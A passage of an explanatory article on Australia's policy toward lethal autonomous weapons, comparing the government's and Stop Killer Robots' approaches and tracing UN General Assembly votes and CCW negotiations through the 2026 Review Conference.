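Much of Byrne's case against the government concerns its spending. The A$50 million that the government announced in 2017 went to Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that links Defence, universities and arms companies. In the 2020 interview Byrne also cited A$40 million for prototypes of an autonomous combat aircraft with Boeing, and A$11 billion over ten years for land vehicles and autonomy. The aircraft is now called the Ghost Bat, and Boeing is building a factory for it near Toowoomba in Queensland.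 The American company Anduril makes the Ghost Shark, an autonomous submarine for the Australian navy, and the first came off the production line in October 2025.

These sums are for autonomous machines, which are not necessarily autonomous weapons in the campaign's sense. A submarine that steers itself is not a killer robot unless it also picks its own targets. The difference may be small, though. After the Boeing aircraft's first flight in 2021, a writer in The Forge, a Defence journal, thought it could become the Australian Defence Force's first fully autonomous lethal weapon system. When Rodsted asked Byrne whether Australians were working on killer robots or the technology for them, she answered "probably" and said it was impossible to know how much university research was contributing to such weapons.

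The smallest sum, A$9 million for a project to study how to build ethics into autonomous weapons, bothered Byrne most. Defence had publicly described one idea, which was to teach a machine not to fire at anything bearing a red cross. Byrne objected that a terrorist group could then make its van immune by painting a red cross on it. This isn't a very good objection, since the same trick can fool a human soldier and misusing the emblem is already illegal. She had a stronger objection to the project's assumption that an autonomous weapon could be lawful if its programmers were careful enough. She wanted Australia to say first that it would never use one without human control.

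She also complained that Defence held its ethics workshops in private, with its own personnel and ethicists who already worked with it. *The Methodology of Ethical AI in Defence*, a paper prepared for the department, proposes ways to reduce the risks of AI projects but, according to McNabb, never mentions the problem of delegating life-and-death decisions to a machine.

Some future officers may also want a limit. SafeGround's 2025 primer cites a survey in which Australian Defence Force Academy cadets were less willing to deploy alongside autonomous systems in scenarios with less human control.

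### A loitering munition under both approaches

The loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead, helps show what the two sides disagree about. Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark explains in NZCity's *From landmines to killer robots* (2024) that it circles over an area looking for pre-programmed targets, then dives onto one and explodes. At first armies used these weapons only against radar installations. Bode said they had since used them against vehicles and people in Ukraine, Syria and Libya.

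Australian companies make such munitions. Australia gave Ukraine 300 of DefendTex's Drone 40s in 2022, and an army special operations unit was trialling the Owl, which can fly 200 kilometres and loiter for 30 minutes, according to Declassified Australia's *Australia Pushes Ahead in the AI Arms Race* (2024). Now imagine a munition with the Owl's range that attacks whatever matches a sensor profile, without asking anyone. (This is a hypothetical weapon, not a description of the Owl.)

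Suppose first that the profile is the signal of a particular type of military radar. Under the government's approach, Defence's lawyers would review the munition and probably pass it, because civilians don't own radars of that type. Testers would measure how often the munition mistakes something else for one of these radars. An officer would then choose an area and a half-hour when civilians were unlikely to be near the radars, and launch the munition. The officer would answer for the attack through the chain of command, even without knowing which radar the munition would hit.

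The campaign's approach gives nearly the same result. Its treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons beyond meaningful human control. According to SafeGround's primer, the second group includes any weapon whose area of operation and running time nobody can limit, or whose triggers nobody can predict. The radar-hunting munition does not target people, its area and flight time are limited, and the officer knows what triggers it. The treaty would therefore permit it, subject to rules on how people keep control, which might include a way to recall it.

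If the munition's profile were instead the body heat and movements of a human being, the campaign's treaty would prohibit it everywhere, however good its sensors. Under the government's approach, whether it was allowed would depend on the review. The reviewers might well reject the munition, because a heat sensor cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or from a wounded soldier, whom the law protects. But they could approve it for use against a remote outpost that only enemy soldiers occupy, and they would not have to publish their reasons.

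A munition that uses a neural network to recognise armoured vehicles is a harder case. Defence would presumably want to know how often the network is wrong. The campaign would also want to know whether the officer can understand what triggers an attack, which is often hard to establish for a neural network. A very accurate but opaque network could therefore satisfy Defence and still fail the campaign's test, so improving accuracy alone will not settle the disagreement.

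Mary Wareham gave a more general reason for a new treaty in the 2024 interview that NZCity republished. She said many governments had expected existing law to guide the development of these weapons, until the Red Cross replied that this law "was written for humans, not for machines".

### The Albanese government's position

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch published an article on Australia's policy. Declassified Australia attributes the article to Wareham. She wrote that Australia often highlights the benefits of new military technology but seems less interested in what its officials call "potential" risks. In 2023 Australia had told the UN General Assembly that the time was "not yet ripe" to negotiate a treaty. It preferred voluntary measures that in her view restrain nobody, such as an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

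Wareham contrasted this with Australia's part in bringing about the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. The contrast is fair, but it may not move the government much. Australia's defence plans presumably never depended on landmines as they now depend on AI. The 2026 National Defence Strategy sets aside about A$425 billion for military capability up to 2035–36 and expects AI to strengthen Australia's forces under the sea and in cyber operations, according to The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026).

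In September 2025 the foreign minister, Penny Wong, appeared to move closer to the campaign's position. In her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate*, she said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines" and that countries must together "set the rules". This went well beyond Bishop's promise of "human interaction". In *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, Byrne (2026) quoted Wong and contrasted her words with the government's policy, which still rejected a new treaty.

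Wong's statement is less of a commitment than it sounds, because she did not say how specific a human decision has to be, which is the point Byrne and Defence disagree about. The government could say that the officer who launches the radar-hunting munition has made the life-and-death decision by choosing the area, the time and the profile, and it could say the same about the munition that targets people.

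The government's formal position has changed less than Wong's language. In May 2025, Australia joined 20 other countries in warning that a process separate from the CCW would be a step backwards (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). In a working paper that November, it said it was "convinced" that the CCW is equipped to address new weapons technologies (Australia, 2025). In *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* (2026), Powell described the country as still refining its official position on the ethical use of autonomous weapons.

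Defence now has an AI policy. A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, called it "the right policy" in 2026 but noted that it was thin on implementation. The military was still reviewing how to turn its principles into working doctrine. Its manuals on targeting and the law of armed conflict did not yet specify what standard a soldier must meet when an ally's AI recommends a target and the soldier, as the human in the loop, has only seconds to approve the strike.

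## From Geneva to the General Assembly, 2021 to 2026

The campaign and the Australian government also disagree about where states should negotiate. Australia wants the talks to stay in the CCW in Geneva, where any party can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots has put more and more effort into the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can decide.

The shift to the General Assembly began after the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Review Conferences can launch treaty negotiations, and the Group of Governmental Experts was due to recommend a policy on autonomous weapons that year but failed to do so, as SafeGround notes in its 2025 primer. The parties let the group continue its discussions but gave it no mandate to negotiate. SafeGround blames a handful of states for abusing the consensus rule.

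Russia cited the same conference in defence of the CCW. According to the United Nations record, it told the First Committee in 2023 that the expert group was "the only and best forum" for the subject and that the 2021 outcome document had reaffirmed this. Russia's argument had some merit because treaty supporters had accepted that document too, but under the consensus rule, refusing it would probably have left them with no talks at all.

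### Why New York

In September 2021 SafeGround began encouraging Pacific governments to support a treaty, but it soon found Geneva a poor place to do so. Elisuessen (2025), in *Mobilising Pacific Voices on Autonomous Weapons at the UN General Assembly*, explains that Nauru is the only Pacific island state in the CCW and that the region's missions in Geneva deal mostly with trade. The Australian branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had spent years working with the same governments, advised SafeGround to try the General Assembly in New York.

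In October 2024 Jeanne Wills of SafeGround attended the First Committee as part of the Stop Killer Robots delegation. She spoke with representatives of Fiji, Kiribati, Palau, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, and none of the Pacific diplomats she dealt with disputed the need for new law. Kiribati co-sponsored that year's resolution and 11 Pacific island states voted for it, though they might well have done so anyway, as about 150 other countries did. Five of the 11 also formally supported negotiating a treaty, which is more significant, but Wills's part in that is hard to measure.

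The Assembly also lets states discuss ethics and human rights in addition to the law of armed conflict, which is the CCW's subject.

### Four resolutions

In 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons, and a resolution followed every year from 2023. UN members vote on each resolution twice, first in the First Committee and some weeks later in the plenary, so two vote counts circulate for each resolution.

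The committee adopted the first resolution on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General for a report on the subject, which drew 91 submissions. The plenary vote on 22 December was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Most of the fall in yes votes was matched by a rise in the number of members not voting. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 26 such members, compared with 16 in the committee.

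In 2024 the Assembly created its own small forum, two days of informal consultations in New York open to every state and to civil society. The committee approved the consultations on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The plenary approved them on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*).

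Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, but that autumn's resolution did not provide for a second round. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) encouraged "further exchanges" and called on the CCW's parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The First Committee approved the text on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the plenary adopted it on 1 December. In both 2024 and 2025, the campaign was "extremely disappointed" that states had not used the resolution to launch negotiations.

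On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, in the newsletter Spoiler Alert).

Support grew very little across these votes. In each of the four years, between 91 and 93 per cent of the countries voting in the committee voted yes. But countries went from voting for a report in 2023 to voting for negotiations in 2026. The 2026 text still has a loophole, because an "instrument" need not be legally binding.

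### How Australia voted

This helps to explain Australia's votes. It voted for the resolution in the plenary in 2023 and, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), again in 2024. It was not among the five opponents in 2026. A country that sees no need for a new treaty can support a report or two days of consultations, and can probably accept a call for negotiations on an unspecified instrument in its preferred forum.

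SafeGround accuses Australia of weakening the 2024 resolution before voting for it. In its primer, the group lists Australia among the states that curtailed the resolution's ambition and "sought to reduce its scope". Stop Killer Robots made a similar complaint at the time about "highly-militarised states", but named none of them. Neither group specified which passages Australia wanted to remove, so the accusation is hard to check.

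It is plausible, though. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who played a leading part in the resolution, told Klare that he regretted the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on international rules. One would expect such cuts from a government that, the following May, joined 20 others in warning against a process separate from the CCW. Diplomats also routinely vote for texts they have helped to weaken.

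### What the campaign asked for in 2026

The campaign used the Assembly to build support but continued to pursue negotiations in Geneva. In its August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked governments to declare in the First Committee that they intended to negotiate, and then to use the Seventh Review Conference in November to mandate negotiations on a new CCW protocol. It said one year would be enough to complete them.

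The fallback was also a CCW procedure. Under Article 8 of the Convention, one or more states can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal to negotiate a protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference follows, and countries outside the CCW can take part.

Article 8 would therefore get round the veto on starting negotiations. The campaign did not explain whether the conference could then adopt a protocol by vote. This matters because a veto at the end of negotiations would be as effective as one at the beginning. The briefing's general advice was that the choice of route or forum mattered less than getting started.

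Walsh made his best-known appeals before this debate about forums. In 2017 he wanted the CCW to act, but any of these forums could produce the international agreement he called for in his letter to Malcolm Turnbull.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group agreed on its text in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a definition of autonomous weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), American and Russian diplomats had deleted or weakened provisions that most others supported.

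In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Australia was not among them. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then circulated a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two smaller CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting an agenda. Russia had insisted that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine, but the restriction would also have applied to civil society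 groups. The United States was among the countries that objected. Russia blocked the agenda again on the Monday.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In a video message, he now urged them to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in a year. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

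The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors outside the closed meetings. The wording changed roughly as follows:

1. Early in the week, the proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The main purpose would be to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
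3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
4. During the night this became a plain "protocol", then a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the result would be binding.
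6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status to a future meeting. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Russia reportedly objected to the last two phrases to be removed, and its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States had helped to weaken the earlier drafts. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the result to opposition from both countries.

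On paper, the new mandate is a slight advance. The expert group's previous task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", so it has moved from drafting parts of an instrument to drafting a whole one. But that instrument could be a set of voluntary guidelines, and Russia or the United States can veto anything stronger.

Treaty supporters could also have used the consensus rule to refuse the weak text. In October the campaign had urged them to do so, calling a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Its allies accepted a weaker mandate anyway. They may have thought a weak process was better than none, or wanted to avoid blame for ending the talks. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, said afterwards that the delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement".

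Australia does not appear in Løvold's account of the week. If addressing new weapons technologies means agreeing on binding rules, the conference is strong evidence against the government's earlier claim that the CCW can address them. But Australia has never accepted that meaning, and an instrument that clarifies existing law and adds voluntary measures would be close to what it has asked for.

### How many states want a treaty?

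Campaigners and reporters cited very different numbers of countries in 2026, because they were counting different things.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | UN members that voted in the First Committee for the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument" | Løvold |
| 130 | Countries that have expressed support for a legally binding instrument, whether or not they belong to the CCW | Stop Killer Robots |
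| 128 | Countries that agreed by consensus to the expert group's text in September, including opponents of a treaty | AFP |
| 98 | States supporting a legally binding instrument at the middle of the Review Conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | States ready, by August, to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text | Stop Killer Robots |

The figure of 128 doesn't measure support for a treaty, and the 163 is weaker evidence of support than it seems, given how Australia has voted. The 98 is probably lower than the 130 because some treaty supporters are outside the CCW or did not speak at the conference.

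For an Article 8 proposal, the 66 matters more than the 98, and it is just one more than the majority required. The 98 may overstate support for such a proposal, because a state may back a treaty in a speech, or be willing to negotiate one by consensus, and still be reluctant to force a conference on the United States and Russia.

### The routes still open

Treaty supporters could stay in the CCW until 2028 and hope that the two powers relent. An instrument that both had accepted would carry more weight with their armed forces than one they had opposed. However, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, said just before the conference that she would be "very surprised" if the two powers agreed to any legal restrictions there. Supporters could also make an Article 8 proposal without waiting for the CCW talks to end.

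The General Assembly could mandate negotiations by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. This would suit the Pacific states that SafeGround has worked with, since all of them are UN members. The majority would probably be smaller than 163, because some of those countries voted to send the matter to the CCW and would object to moving it elsewhere. Opponents would also take part in the negotiations and could spoil the text, as Mary Wareham feared.

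Herlofson preferred a third route, and urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. A group of willing governments would call a conference and set its rules, so no opponent could hold it up. The process would need a government willing to lead it, and Austria is an obvious candidate because it tabled the Assembly resolutions and hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024. But in late 2024 Kmentt still wanted the Assembly to work alongside the expert group, and in October 2026 Austria proposed a CCW protocol.

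The main objection to leaving the CCW is that the United States and Russia would stay out of the resulting treaty, so it would bind only the states that chose to join. This is true, but it is a weaker argument for the CCW than it looks, because states also choose whether to join each CCW protocol. Russia could tolerate a text adopted by consensus, but it would not have to ratify it.

Supporters reply, as Walsh did in 2015, that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among countries that never join. But that stigma seems to weaken when members fear a neighbour that ignores it. Landmines were one of Walsh's examples, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

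Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatize, because stigma depends on being able to accuse somebody. A landmine in a field is evidence that an army used landmines, but after a drone strike, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A ban on weapons designed to target people might be somewhat easier to police, since manufacturers have to tell customers what their products do.

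A treaty without the major powers would probably affect their allies most. If Australia joined, its projects with Boeing and Anduril would have to stay within the treaty's limits even if American law allowed more. That gives Australia a practical reason to prefer a forum where the United States has a veto. If Australia stayed out of the treaty, it could have to explain why to Pacific neighbours that had joined.
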